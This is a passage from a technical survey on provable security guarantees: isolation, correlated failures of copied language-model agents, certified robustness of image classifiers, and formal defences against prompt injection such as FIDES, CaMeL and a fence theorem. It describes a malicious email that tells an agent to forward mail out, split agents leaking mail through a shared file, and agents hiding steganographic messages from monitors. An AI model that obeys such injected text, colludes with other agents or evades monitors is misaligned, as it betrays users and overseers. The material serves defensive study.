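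The proofs assume that the hardware behaves as documented, and that the start-up code and a few pieces of hand-written assembly code are correct. The result about reading data does not cover timing channels, where a program learns something from how long an operation takes. Somebody also has to set the permissions sensibly. If the camera software is allowed to send messages to the flight controller, seL4 will deliver them, and the flight controller has to handle whatever they contain.

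Isolation would protect the delivery drone from hacked camera software, but not from a satellite receiver that is being fed false signals, because the drone needs the receiver's readings to steer.

### When one input fools every copy

All the counts above assume that corrupting one part does not corrupt the others. If three of the drone's five sensors are satellite receivers, a single transmitter can corrupt all three at once, and the guarantee for two corrupted sensors no longer applies.

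Redundancy protects less well when the parts are copies of a language model. Suppose a company runs seven copies of its email agent and sends a message only if at least five approve. Under the Byzantine generals bound, seven parts can tolerate two corrupted ones. But all seven copies have the same parameters and read the same incoming email, so an email that fools one will probably fool the rest, taking the number of corrupted parts from zero to seven.

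Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses an older model of software failures to measure this for AI systems that write code and AI systems that check it. Let $a(x)$ and $b(x)$ be the probabilities that two parts fail on input $x$. If nothing but the input links the failures, then over ordinary inputs

$$\Pr[\text{both fail}] = \mathbb{E}[a]\,\mathbb{E}[b] + \mathrm{Cov}(a, b).$$

The covariance is positive when the same inputs tend to be hard for both parts. Suppose the same 1% of messages fool both agents in a pair, and no other message fools either. If the failures were independent, one message in 10,000 would fool both. The true figure is one in 100, because the covariance adds 0.99 percentage points. An attacker will send a message from that 1%, which will fool both agents.

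In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that people had written separately to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. According to Ghanem, two preprints from 2026 repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and also found many shared failures, and another group found that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. Ghanem's own central hypothesis, that AI systems with a common origin fail together when they build, defend and test software, has not been tested.

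These studies mostly cover ordinary mistakes, and attacks may behave differently. The gradient attacks of Hofer and colleagues rarely carried over from a small model to stronger ones, but the ring attack on KataGo carried over to a different type of neural network. Using different models probably helps, but nobody can yet say by how much, and a designer who buys from two vendors may still get two models trained on much the same text. Ghanem thinks fixed programs and formal proofs are better at preventing shared failures, because they don't miss the same faults a model does, at least among the kinds of fault they cover.

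The designer should at least count possible causes of corruption instead of parts. Suppose nine agents run on three models, three agents to each. Nine agents can reach agreement when any two are corrupted, but one email may corrupt all three agents on the same model. Three generals could each simulate the agents on one model, so the old impossibility proof applies and the nine agents can't be sure of reaching agreement without signatures. In 1998 Matthias Fitzi and Ueli Maurer showed that agreement is possible if no three of the groups that an attacker might control together include every agent. Adding a tenth agent on a fourth model would therefore be enough.

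If an ordinary program counts the votes, three models are enough to withstand the failure of one, as with sensors. The program needs something simple to compare, such as the list of recipients, because two models rarely write the same reply word for word.

### Safe agents in an unsafe system

So far, this section has assumed that the honest parts stay honest. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, in the 2026 version of *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), argue that this assumption is wrong for AI agents that talk to each other, and that agents which are safe individually can form an unsafe system.

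Suppose, for example, that the company splits the email agent in two. One agent can read the mailbox but can't send anything, and the other can write to anyone but can't read the mailbox. Neither can leak the user's mail by itself, but they can leak it together if the first agent writes summaries to a shared file and the second uses that file when answering strangers.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe an experiment by Jones and others with the same structure. Claude 3 Opus, a capable model, refused harmful requests. A version of Llama 2 70B with its safeguards removed complied with them but was not very capable, so it counts as "safe" only because it lacked the ability to do harm alone. Either model alone succeeded in producing vulnerable code less than 3% of the time. An attacker who gave the difficult, harmless-looking steps to Claude and the rest to Llama succeeded 43% of the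 time.

For their attacker model, they start from the usual worst case in computer security, in which a single adversary controls all the corrupted parts. They then add features that matter for agents:

- where the harmful intent comes from, which may be a person, the agent's own training or a mixture of the two
- how much the agents do without human direction
- where the attacker sits in the network, and how far the attacker's influence spreads from there
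- whether the attacker can set the agents' goals or write to their shared memory

The most important addition is that corrupted agents can corrupt others, so the coalition can grow. Fawzi and colleagues justified a fixed set of corrupted sensors by saying that taking over another one takes much longer than estimating the state. With language agents, a single prompt-injection message may be enough to take over another agent. Suppose a group of seven agents can withstand two corrupted ones, and each corrupted agent corrupts one more per round. If one agent is corrupted at the start, four are corrupted after two rounds, and the guarantee no longer holds.

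Cryptographers have dealt with spreading attackers since 1991, when Rafail Ostrovsky and Moti Yung proposed regularly restoring corrupted computers to a clean state so that the number corrupted at any one time stays low. This works less well if the same message can immediately corrupt the restored agent again. A security claim about such a system needs a limit on how fast corruption spreads as well as the number of agents corrupted at the start. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues don't quantify any of the features in their model, so a designer can use it to decide what to consider but not yet to support a security claim.

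They also say that agents talking in ordinary language fall outside the attacker models of Byzantine fault tolerance and secure multi-party computation (joint calculation on private data). This is only partly true, because a corrupted language agent fits the Byzantine model, in which a faulty part may do anything. Honest language agents, however, may break the model's assumptions. Lamport and colleagues assume that a loyal general follows the algorithm whatever messages he receives, even when a traitor lies to him about the order. An honest language agent may instead change its behaviour because of what a liar writes.

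### What composable proofs offer

Cryptographers also found that protocols which were secure alone could fail together. Lowe's attack on the Needham–Schroeder protocol, for instance, combines messages from two runs of it. In 2001 Ran Canetti published a general answer called universal composability. The designer first describes an ideal version of the component, run by somebody everyone trusts. The proof then shows that for every attack on the real component there is an equivalent attack on the ideal one, such that no surrounding program $Z$ can tell which it is dealing with:

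$$\left|\Pr[Z = 1 \text{ with the real one}] - \Pr[Z = 1 \text{ with the ideal one}]\right| \le \varepsilon.$$

Since $Z$ stands for everything else that might be running, the component stays secure in any larger system within the stated limits. The errors add up, so a system with 1,000 such components, each with $\varepsilon = 2^{-60}$, has a total error of at most about $2^{-50}$.

This doesn't contradict Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, because "safe" means something much weaker for their agents. An agent usually counts as safe because it behaved well in tests, with particular inputs and no hostile partners. A composable proof has to cover every possible partner from the start. Such a proof for a language agent would require a precise description of the ideal agent, and Villa and colleagues could not even find a program that recognises a good answer.

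A composable proof would not fix the split email agent either. Even if each half were proven to behave exactly like its ideal version, the ideal reader is allowed to write summaries and the ideal sender is allowed to send what it finds in the shared file, so the ideal pair leaks the mailbox too. Somebody still has to specify what the two may do together and check that their separate permissions don't combine to allow more.

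A monitor could read the shared file, but agents may be able to hide messages in innocent-looking text. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report that some methods of doing this are statistically undetectable if the agents share a secret key. They also describe an attempt to destroy hidden messages by paraphrasing everything a team of software-writing agents said to each other. The team's successes fell from 15 out of 50 to 3 or 4, depending on the method, and some hidden messages could still get through.

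They therefore recommend limiting the agents' surroundings, such as their permissions and shared files, to cap the damage even if nobody notices the attack. For example, if the reader may pass the sender exactly one of 16 fixed phrases each day, at a fixed time, each phrase carries at most 4 bits, whatever code the two agents have agreed on. Leaking a 128-bit key this way would take at least 32 days.

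## What can be proved about learned perception and learned policies?

The arguments about compromised sensors rely on knowing how uncompromised ones behave, which is harder with a camera. Suppose the delivery drone photographs its landing site and a neural network classifies the site as clear or occupied. Nobody can write down a formula for pictures of clear landing sites, which is why engineers train a network to recognise them. They can sometimes prove that the network's answer for a particular picture won't change if an attacker alters the picture by less than a stated amount.

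### How much may the attacker change?

The changes in adversarial examples can be too faint to see on a screen, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*. Random changes of that size rarely do harm, but an attacker can find harmful ones with little computation.

A simplified example shows why. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel has 150,528 values. Suppose the network's score is their sum. If every value changes by the same tiny amount in a random direction, most of the changes cancel out. If an attacker instead lowers every value by that amount, the score typically changes $\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388$ times as much.

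The usual budget is a maximum distance between the original and the altered picture. With colour values scaled to run from 0 to 1, and $\delta_i$ for the change to value $i$, the distance is

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2 + \dots + \delta_d^2}.$$

The attacker may know everything about the network and choose any change within the budget. Designers have often tested their networks only against known attacks, with the poor results described earlier. Checking every possible change exactly is NP-complete for common types of network, according to Brau and colleagues. Researchers therefore look for a certificate, here a radius around a given picture within which the network's answer provably cannot change.

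A certificate proves that the network gives the same answer for every picture within the certified radius, but that answer may be wrong. A certificate can hold, for example, when the network classifies an occupied landing site as clear. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly and with a certified radius at least as large as the budget.

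### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid analysing the network at all. They add random noise to the picture many times, run the network on each noisy copy and return the most common answer. The noise in each colour value follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The proof goes like this:

1. Let A be the most common answer. The network gives it for a share of at least $p_A$ of the noisy copies, and gives no other answer for more than $p_B$.
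2. The attacker adds $\delta$ to the picture. This moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$ but does not change its shape, so the old and new clouds overlap.
3. Nobody knows which noisy copies get an answer other than A, so assume the worst. They do most damage if they lie as far as possible in the direction of $\delta$, because the move makes those copies more common. The worst possible network therefore answers A on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, and something else on the other.
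4. Only the position along $\delta$ now matters, and along that line the cloud is an ordinary bell curve. Write $\Phi(z)$ for the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations from its centre. The boundary starts at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from the centre, and the attack brings the centre $\|\delta\|_2$ closer to it. A's share is then still at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$.
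5. By the same reasoning, the share of any other answer rises to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$.

A stays ahead as long as the first share exceeds the second, which is true whenever $\|\delta\|_2$ is below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius without knowing more about the network. The proof holds no matter how the attacker chooses $\delta$, as does the median argument for the drone's altitude.

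In practice, the defender has to estimate $p_A$ by sampling. Cohen and colleagues use 100,000 noisy copies of each input and accept a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong. Unlike tests on an archive of known attacks, this sampling gives a valid bound, because the defender draws the noise and the theorem extends the result from random noise to the worst change the certificate covers.

Certifying one picture took 110 seconds on a 2019 graphics card, while classifying one using only 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. The classifier abstains if no answer is clearly ahead. Cohen and colleagues warn that a change just inside the radius can make it abstain often, so a drone would need a safe fallback.

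### What does a radius of 1.16 allow?

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5, and the network answers "clear" for 99% of the noisy copies and "occupied" for 1%. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33,

$$R = 0.25 \times (2.33 + 2.33) \approx 1.16.$$

An attacker who spreads a distance of 1.16 evenly over all 150,528 values can change each by $1.16/388 \approx 0.003$, which is less than one grey level out of 255. The attacker could instead switch one colour value from dark to full, which uses 1 of the 1.16. Between these extremes, Cohen and colleagues calculate that a radius of 1 allows changes of 25 levels to 100 pixels or 8 levels to 1,000.

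A sticker far exceeds this budget. One that covers 2% of the picture changes about 3,000 colour values. If each changes by half the full range, the distance is $0.5 \times \sqrt{3000} \approx 27$, more than 20 times the certified radius.

Many pictures are not certified even at a small radius. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of their test pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1. More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture, so accuracy without an attack fell from 67% for the classifier used at radius 0.5 to 57% for the one used at radius 1. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues raised the certified share at radius 0.5 to 71% by using an image-generating model to remove the noise before classification.

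### Networks whose scores change slowly

Another approach is to build a network whose scores cannot change quickly. A network has Lipschitz constant $L$ if moving the picture by a distance $r$ never moves its list of scores by more than $Lr$. If the highest score leads the second highest by $M$, the answer is safe within a radius of

$$\frac{M}{L\sqrt{2}}.$$

With $L = 1$ and a lead of 1, the radius is about 0.71. The calculation takes one run of the network and has no sampling error.

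It is difficult to keep $L$ small. The simplest bound on $L$ multiplies the layers' Lipschitz constants, so 50 layers that can each double a change in their input give a bound of $2^{50}$, which makes the certified radius practically zero. Designers therefore use layers that never enlarge a change, such as rotations of the data, and train the network to score the right answer well above the others.

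*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach up to two billion parameters. It certified 41.2% of ImageNet images at a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), with 57.0% accuracy without an attack. A second model, trained for radius 1, certified 22.4% at that radius, with 41.0% accuracy without an attack. These are large improvements on earlier Lipschitz networks, but Cohen and colleagues had certified 37% at radius 1 seven years earlier. Their certificates have a 0.1% chance of error. The newer ones don't, but removing that chance greatly reduces accuracy at this radius.

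The method is also hard to apply to transformers, the type of network behind language models and many recent vision systems. Brau and colleagues explain that a transformer's standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and they know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of older designs.

### From one picture to a whole flight

A drone makes many decisions in a flight, and certificates for single pictures do not automatically give a guarantee about the whole flight. Suppose a flight involves 200 pictures and each has a 99% chance of being certified, independently of the others. All 200 are certified on only $0.99^{200} \approx 13\%$ of flights. On the rest, the attacker can alter an uncertified picture and make the drone turn the wrong way. The drone then photographs places it would not otherwise have seen, and the certificates for the original route do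 not cover those pictures.

Requiring every decision to stay the same is also stricter than necessary. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) gives the example of the video game Pong, where a wrong move matters much less when the ball is far away. The paper therefore certifies the total reward for a whole episode, such as one game or one flight.

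In their method, policy smoothing, the agent adds fresh noise to each observation and acts on the result. It does not need thousands of copies per decision. The attacker can change every observation and may know everything that has happened so far, including the earlier noise, but not the noise that the agent is about to add. The attacker's budget $B$ covers the whole episode:

$$\sqrt{\|\delta_1\|_2^2 + \|\delta_2\|_2^2 + \dots + \|\delta_T\|_2^2} \le B.$$

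The attacker can save this budget for critical moments, such as when the ball is close to the paddle. The budget limits only the size of the changes, so the attack does not have to be hard to detect, as the illusory attacks on learned controllers did.

It is tempting to treat the episode as one very long picture and reuse the proof of Cohen and colleagues. But their proof needs the attack to move the cloud of noisy copies without changing its shape. An adaptive attacker can choose the second change after seeing how the agent reacted to the first noisy observation, which distorts the cloud. Kumar and colleagues prove that the guarantee survives anyway. For the purposes of the bound, an adaptive attacker is no worse than one who spends the whole budget on a single value in the first observation. If the smoothed agent reaches some target with probability $p$ when nobody attacks, then under attack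 it reaches the target with probability at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right).$$

The target can be any event, such as the drone staying within 3 metres of its route. If it does so on 99% of flights without an attack, and $B$ and $\sigma$ are both 0.5, it stays within 3 metres on at least 91% of flights under attack, so $\varepsilon$ in the security claim is 9%. To reduce $\varepsilon$ to one in a million against the same attacker, the failure rate without an attack would have to be about 4 in a billion. By the $3/n$ rule, showing this would take around 700 million flights without a failure, which only a simulator could provide.

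Kumar and colleagues tested the method on Pong, another video game and two simple control tasks. In a version of Pong that ends after one goal, and in a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the method guaranteed a higher reward under any attack within the budget than an undefended agent earned under one practical attack.

The guarantee became useless for a full game of Pong, in which the winner needs 21 goals. Repeating an attack in 21 rounds takes only $\sqrt{21} \approx 4.6$ times the budget of a single round, so the agent needs 4.6 times as much noise in every frame to keep the same guarantee, and it can't play with that much noise. The bound also allows for the possibility that one early change could ruin all later play, which is far too pessimistic for Pong, where each round is nearly independent of the ones before it.

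Long flights have the same problem. Suppose the attacker can change each observation by up to 0.05, so that $B = 0.05\sqrt{T}$ for $T$ observations. If $\sigma = 0.5$ and the success rate without attacks is 99%, the guaranteed success rate is 91% for 100 observations but only 20% for 1,000.

### Attackers who don't need small changes

All of these guarantees assume that the attacker makes small changes to an existing input. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that real attackers are rarely so restricted. They identify more than fifty papers that give the attacker a random starting example and a maximum distance, and most of these papers barely discuss a real system that someone might attack in this way. They sort attackers by what they may submit:

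- **A change nobody can notice.** Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing case in which an attacker needs this.
- **Any change that preserves the content.** Somebody streaming a boxing match illegally can crop the video to get it past a copyright filter, and the viewers won't mind.
- **Anything that looks normal to people.** A banned visitor might wear a disguise that fools a face-recognition camera without making the guards suspicious.
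- **Anything with a particular content.** A spammer can write any message that still delivers the advertisement.
- **Anything at all.** A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can hold whatever they like up to its camera.

The email agent's attacker belongs in the last group. They write the whole message, so there is no original to measure a distance from.

Researchers often justify studying small changes to images with the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make driverless cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues point out that putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down would be easier and would work every time. They add that the distance between two images' pixel values is a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel is a large change by this measure, but hardly anyone would see it.

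The proofs are still valid, but they often assume the wrong attacker. Someone who can put stickers on a sign can usually make fainter changes too, so a network that fails against small changes has a real weakness. But a certificate that a network withstands small changes is little evidence that it withstands a sticker.

### Certificates for stickers and other changes

Researchers have since proved guarantees for attackers who make large changes of particular kinds. The sticker attacker can change every pixel in one small area, or patch, but nothing outside it. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes PatchCleanser, a defence that Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022. It covers parts of the picture with masks, chosen so that at least one mask hides the whole patch wherever it is. Suppose the network classifies the clean picture correctly under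 every mask and every pair of masks. Then no patch can change the final answer:

1. The defence classifies the picture once under each mask. The mask that hides the patch must give the right answer, so if all the answers agree, they are right.
2. If they disagree, the defence takes each mask that gave a minority answer and adds every possible second mask. It accepts the minority answer only if the answer never changes.
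3. A wrong answer fails this test, because one of the second masks hides the patch. If the right answer is in the minority, it passes under the mask that already hides the patch.
4. If no minority answer passes, the defence returns the majority answer, which must then be right.

On ImageNet, PatchCleanser has a certified accuracy of 62.1% against any square patch covering 2% of the picture, and an accuracy of 83.9% without an attack. It does much worse on road signs if the network has not been trained on masked pictures. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) tested it on German signs with patches covering 2.4% of the picture. It certified only 1.7% of pictures with one network and 4.8% with another. Training the networks on masked pictures raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, and reduced accuracy without an attack by 0.6 and 2.4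 points. The test used 2,000 pictures and digital patches, not real stickers. If a sign 75 centimetres wide fills the picture, the certificate covers one square sticker about 12 centimetres wide. It doesn't cover a larger sticker, or two stickers far apart.

A designer can also settle for detecting the patch. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports a method that can certify almost every picture it classifies correctly, but the certificate guarantees only that a successful attack triggers an alarm.

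For some physical changes, smoothing works if the noise is of the same kind as the attack. If the attacker can brighten or darken the whole picture, the defender adds a random amount of brightness to each copy instead of separate noise to each value, and the same formula gives a radius in units of brightness. With $\sigma = 0.2$ and the same 99% and 1% as before, the radius is about 0.47, nearly half the range from black to white (ignoring values that reach either end). Measured over all 150,528 values, this is a distance of about 180, compared with 1.16 for arbitrary changes. Proofs can cover such large changes because the attacker chooses only one number.

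Rotation is harder to certify against because rotating a picture requires recalculating its pixels. In 2021 Linyi Li and colleagues certified 30.4% of ImageNet pictures against rotations of up to 30 degrees. In 2025 Zijian Huang and colleagues published certificates for systems that combine several sensors.

Other papers limit the attacker in different ways. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) considers an attacker who falsifies some of the labels in the training data. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) limits the sum of the changes and claims to certify 84.3% of pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, at a radius of 0.5. The method calculates the effect of noise on a linear approximation of the network, so the certificate is a proof about the real network only if it also accounts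 for the error in that approximation.

Leaving that claim aside, these are some of the strongest recent results, with PatchCleanser's older result for comparison:

| Pictures | Attacker's budget | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Distance of 0.14 | 41.2% | 57.0% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | Distance of 1 | 22.4% | 41.0% | Hu and colleagues |
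| CIFAR-10, with extra training data | Distance of 0.14 | 81.7% | 92.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | One square patch, 2% of the picture | 62.1% | 83.9% | PatchCleanser |
| German road signs | One patch, 2.4% of the picture | 60.0% | 2.4 points lower than with ordinary training | *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs* |

PatchCleanser's 62.1% and the other network's 41.2% are for different attacks, so the higher figure does not make PatchCleanser more secure. PatchCleanser's guarantee covers only stickers, and the other network's covers only faint changes spread over the whole picture. Neither guarantee covers an attacker who can use both at once.

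Limits on how much an attacker can change a picture do not cover a stop sign that somebody has knocked down, because the camera then takes an accurate picture of a junction with no sign. Gilmer and colleagues note that driverless cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because wind also blows signs over. The car could, for example, use a map of junctions or slow down at any junction where it cannot tell who has priority. A proof that the car stops safely would then have to cover the map and the driving rules as well as the network that reads signs.

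## How is the adversary modelled for AI agents that read untrusted text?

The email agent's attacker writes the whole message, so recent work models an attacker who can write any text but is limited in where they can put it and how much of the agent's behaviour they can see.

### What can the email attacker do?

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who fits the email agent well. This attacker can alter anything the agent's tools fetch from untrusted sources, such as incoming mail and web pages. They can see the effects of some tool calls, for instance when the agent emails them or visits their website, but not the language model's inputs or outputs. They know the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions but can't change them. The paper counts the user among the defenders.

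*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) allows a stronger attacker, who may be the user or may plant text in the notes that an agent keeps between sessions. If the email agent saves notes about the mail it reads, anybody who knows its address can plant text in them.

The attacker's budget in the running example is 1,000 messages. If each message had an independent 0.1% chance of making the model obey, at least one would work with probability

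$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%,$$

and a real attacker would also learn from the failures. Nobody can prove a useful upper limit on that 0.1%. The designer can instead assume that the model obeys any text it reads, the first time it reads it. The number of attempts then hardly matters, and the guarantee has to come from the ordinary code that decides what the model may read and do.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) formalises this assumption. The attacker chooses which texts the model treats as instructions, which tool call each one causes, and when the model obeys. The call can include anything in the agent's memory. Spotlighting, one of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, fails under this assumption however it marks the untrusted text. For any marking that preserves the text, some possible model reads marked text exactly as another model reads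 unmarked text, and the attacker may choose that model.

### Labels on every value

Information-flow control dates from the 1970s. It attaches security labels to data and keeps them attached for as long as the data is in the system, as *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, applies it to agents in three steps:

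1. **Label each value by its source.** One label records whether the value is trusted, and another lists who may read it. The user's request is trusted. The text of an incoming email is untrusted, and its permitted readers might be the sender and the recipients.
2. **Pass the labels on.** A value computed from several others is untrusted if any of them is, and only people who may read all of them may read it. If Ann and Bob may read one email, and Bob and Cem another, only Bob may read a summary of both. Whatever a language model writes gets the combined label of everything in its context, because nobody can tell which parts influenced it.
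3. **Check the labels before each action.** An action with real consequences, such as sending an email, may go ahead only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to take it. Data may go only to people who may read it.

The rule about readers would not stop an attacker from triggering an action, but it limits what the action can give away.

Applied this simply, the method makes an agent nearly useless. Once the model has read one incoming email, its whole context is untrusted, and the check blocks every consequential action for the rest of the conversation. FIDES therefore stores each untrusted value in a variable and shows the planner, the language model that chooses the actions, only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to a tool without seeing its contents. If the task requires reading the contents, the planner can send the variable to a second, "quarantined" model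 that has no tools, and FIDES stores the answer in another variable.

### One malicious email

Suppose the user asks the agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to their manager. One of the emails comes from an attacker and tells the agent to forward the newest message in the mailbox to an outside address.

1. The planner has seen only the user's request, and calls the tool that reads mail. FIDES labels the emails as untrusted and puts them in a variable, so the planner never sees the attacker's instruction.
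2. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise the variable. Assume that this model obeys the attacker. It has no way to send mail, so the worst it can do is write something other than an honest summary. FIDES stores the result as untrusted.
3. The planner calls the sending tool, with the manager as the recipient and the stored summary as the text. Only the user's request influenced the choice of action and recipient, so the check allows the call.
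4. If the planner had opened the first variable instead, its context would have become untrusted. The check would then have refused to send anything, whether or not the planner obeyed the attacker.

The rule about readers could still block step 3, because the manager may not have received the original emails. Costa and colleagues point out that a designer can drop this rule for actions that depend only on trusted text, since the user presumably meant to share the information.

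The attacker receives no mail but can decide what the manager reads. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. The email could also make the model return a summary that says a late project is on schedule, or one with a link to a fake login page. A stricter rule could require the text of the message to be trusted too, but then the agent could never send a summary of incoming mail, because every such summary is untrusted.

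For some tasks, the planner needs some information from the emails. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting that somebody has requested, the planner must find out whether an email contains a request. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering "yes" or "no" and show the planner the answer. The attacker can falsify it, but each answer gives them only one bit of influence, which is too little to carry an instruction, so the designer may decide to let the planner act on it. The number of attempts matters again, because 1,000 emails could put 1,000 false meetings in the calendar.

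FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which means that secret data does not flow directly into anything the attacker can see. The attacker may still learn something from which tools the agent calls and in what order.

### Planning before reading

FIDES lets the planner choose one action at a time. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, makes the planner write the whole plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. Both systems build on the programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to give one model the tools and have another read the untrusted text.

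*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the plan in CaMeL is a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks every tool call against the designer's rules.

Separating the planner from the model that reads untrusted text protects the choice of actions but not the values used in those actions. In one of Nikolaou and colleagues' examples, the plan is to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting. An attacker who writes in the channel can't add a step to this plan, but can make the reading model return the attacker's address. The designer can block this with a rule that recipients must come from a trusted source. The rule also blocks the plan when there is no attack, so the user would have to supply the address.

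CaMeL applies such a rule only when the program reaches the call. CaMeLoT, an extension to CaMeL, checks the plan before running any of it. It turns the program into a finite set of states and gives them to a model checker, which is software that examines every possible path. The rule about recipients becomes

$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{message sent} \Rightarrow \text{recipient trusted}),$$

where $\mathbf{AG}$ means "on every path, at every step". If some path breaks the rule, the planner gets a description of that path and tries to repair the plan. CaMeLoT can also check that something eventually happens, for example that the agent resolves or escalates a security incident before it finishes. The model checker allows every loop to stop after any number of rounds, so it sometimes rejects a plan that is actually safe.

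### Does the action serve the user's request?

Labels record where a value came from, but not whether an action is what the user wanted. Siu and colleagues argue that a definition of an attack needs both. "Bake at 350°F" on a recipe site and "email all data" in a message are both instructions from outsiders, but a user who asked the agent to follow the recipe wants it to obey the first. They call an action secure if it has four properties:

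- **Task alignment:** the user's request is one that the agent may carry out, and its actions so far serve that request.
- **Action alignment:** the next action serves the request too.
- **Source authorization:** the instructions behind the action come from somebody with the authority to give them.
- **Data isolation:** information goes only to places that may receive it.

Forwarding the newest email to the attacker fails the last three. The false summary is harder to classify, because the user asked the agent to send the manager a summary. Whether it fails action alignment depends on whether the judge can tell that the summary is false.

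Siu and colleagues define the properties by assuming five ideal functions, which they call oracles. One identifies the inputs that acted as instructions, another finds where each input came from, and the other three determine what the user wants and whether the agent's behaviour serves it. Siu and colleagues say nobody can yet reliably identify which text caused a model's action. FIDES avoids this problem by treating everything in the planner's context as a possible instruction, which is safe but blocks more actions.

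Their formal definition also has a flaw. Write $H_a = 1$ if the action serves the user's request. Action alignment requires $H_a = 1$. Source authorization requires that, for every source $s$ of the instructions,

$$s \text{ is authenticated} \quad\text{or}\quad H_a = 1.$$

Any action that passes the first test also passes the second, so source authorization adds nothing. Siu and colleagues give the example of a cooking assistant that, while ordering ingredients, finds text in a recipe telling it to pay with a particular card. They call this a violation even though the purchase serves the request, but their formula accepts it. To protect the choice of card, a designer has to require that it come from a trusted source even when the purchase serves the request, as FIDES can for the recipient of a message.

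The four properties come from sorting the attacks in 87 papers and cover one agent working for one user. They are not claimed to be complete.

### An agent that never obeys

A much older property, noninterference, needs no judgement about what the user wants. It says that changing the secrets cannot change what the attacker sees. For any secrets $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and any attacker input $a$,

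$$\mathrm{Obs}(\sigma_1, a) = \mathrm{Obs}(\sigma_2, a).$$

An agent with this property leaks nothing, but Dongol argues that the property is too strong for a useful agent. For example, an assistant might answer meeting requests with the times when its user is free. Different calendars produce different replies, so the assistant violates noninterference even if nobody attacks it. The designer could list the permitted disclosures, but would need a new list for each task. Costa and colleagues similarly rejected noninterference because it would more or less forbid an agent that has read something secret from taking any action that outsiders can see.

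Dongol asks instead whether prompt injection lets the attacker learn anything they could not have learned by using the agent normally. His framework, PlanTERS, compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent. Both follow the same plan, and a monitor (an ordinary program) allows or refuses each tool call in both. The only difference is that the reference agent's model never follows instructions in untrusted text.

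Two secrets leak if there are two runs in which the attacker sends the same input but sees different things, depending on the secret. The agent is relatively secure if, for all $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$,

$$\text{the agent leaks } (\sigma_1, \sigma_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the reference agent leaks } (\sigma_1, \sigma_2).$$

The matching runs must start with the same memory and trusted inputs, but the attacker may send the reference agent a different message. Suppose an attacker emails an agent telling it to send its user's calendar, and it does. This counts as secure, because the reference agent would have sent the same calendar in response to a meeting request. If the attacker also asks for a password reset code and gets it, the agent is insecure, because no meeting request would have revealed the code.

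The definition can be too lenient. Suppose an agent is designed to tell people whether they have guessed a four-digit PIN correctly. An attacker can tell any two PINs apart by guessing one of them, so the reference agent already leaks the difference between every pair. An injection that reveals the whole PIN at once therefore counts as relatively secure, even though guessing the PIN could take thousands of attempts. Dongol gives a stricter version, uniform relative security, which rejects this injection because the attacker's message to the reference agent can't depend on the secrets.

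### The fence theorem

Dongol's main theorem is about a simple monitor called a fence. When the agent first reads untrusted text, the fence revokes every tool that an injected instruction could call, and nothing gives those tools back. The theorem says that an agent with such a fence is relatively secure, whatever its plan and whichever texts its model obeys. The proof goes roughly like this:

1. Before the first untrusted read, the model has no attacker's text to obey, so the agent does exactly what the reference agent does.
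2. At that read, the monitor revokes the same tools in both.
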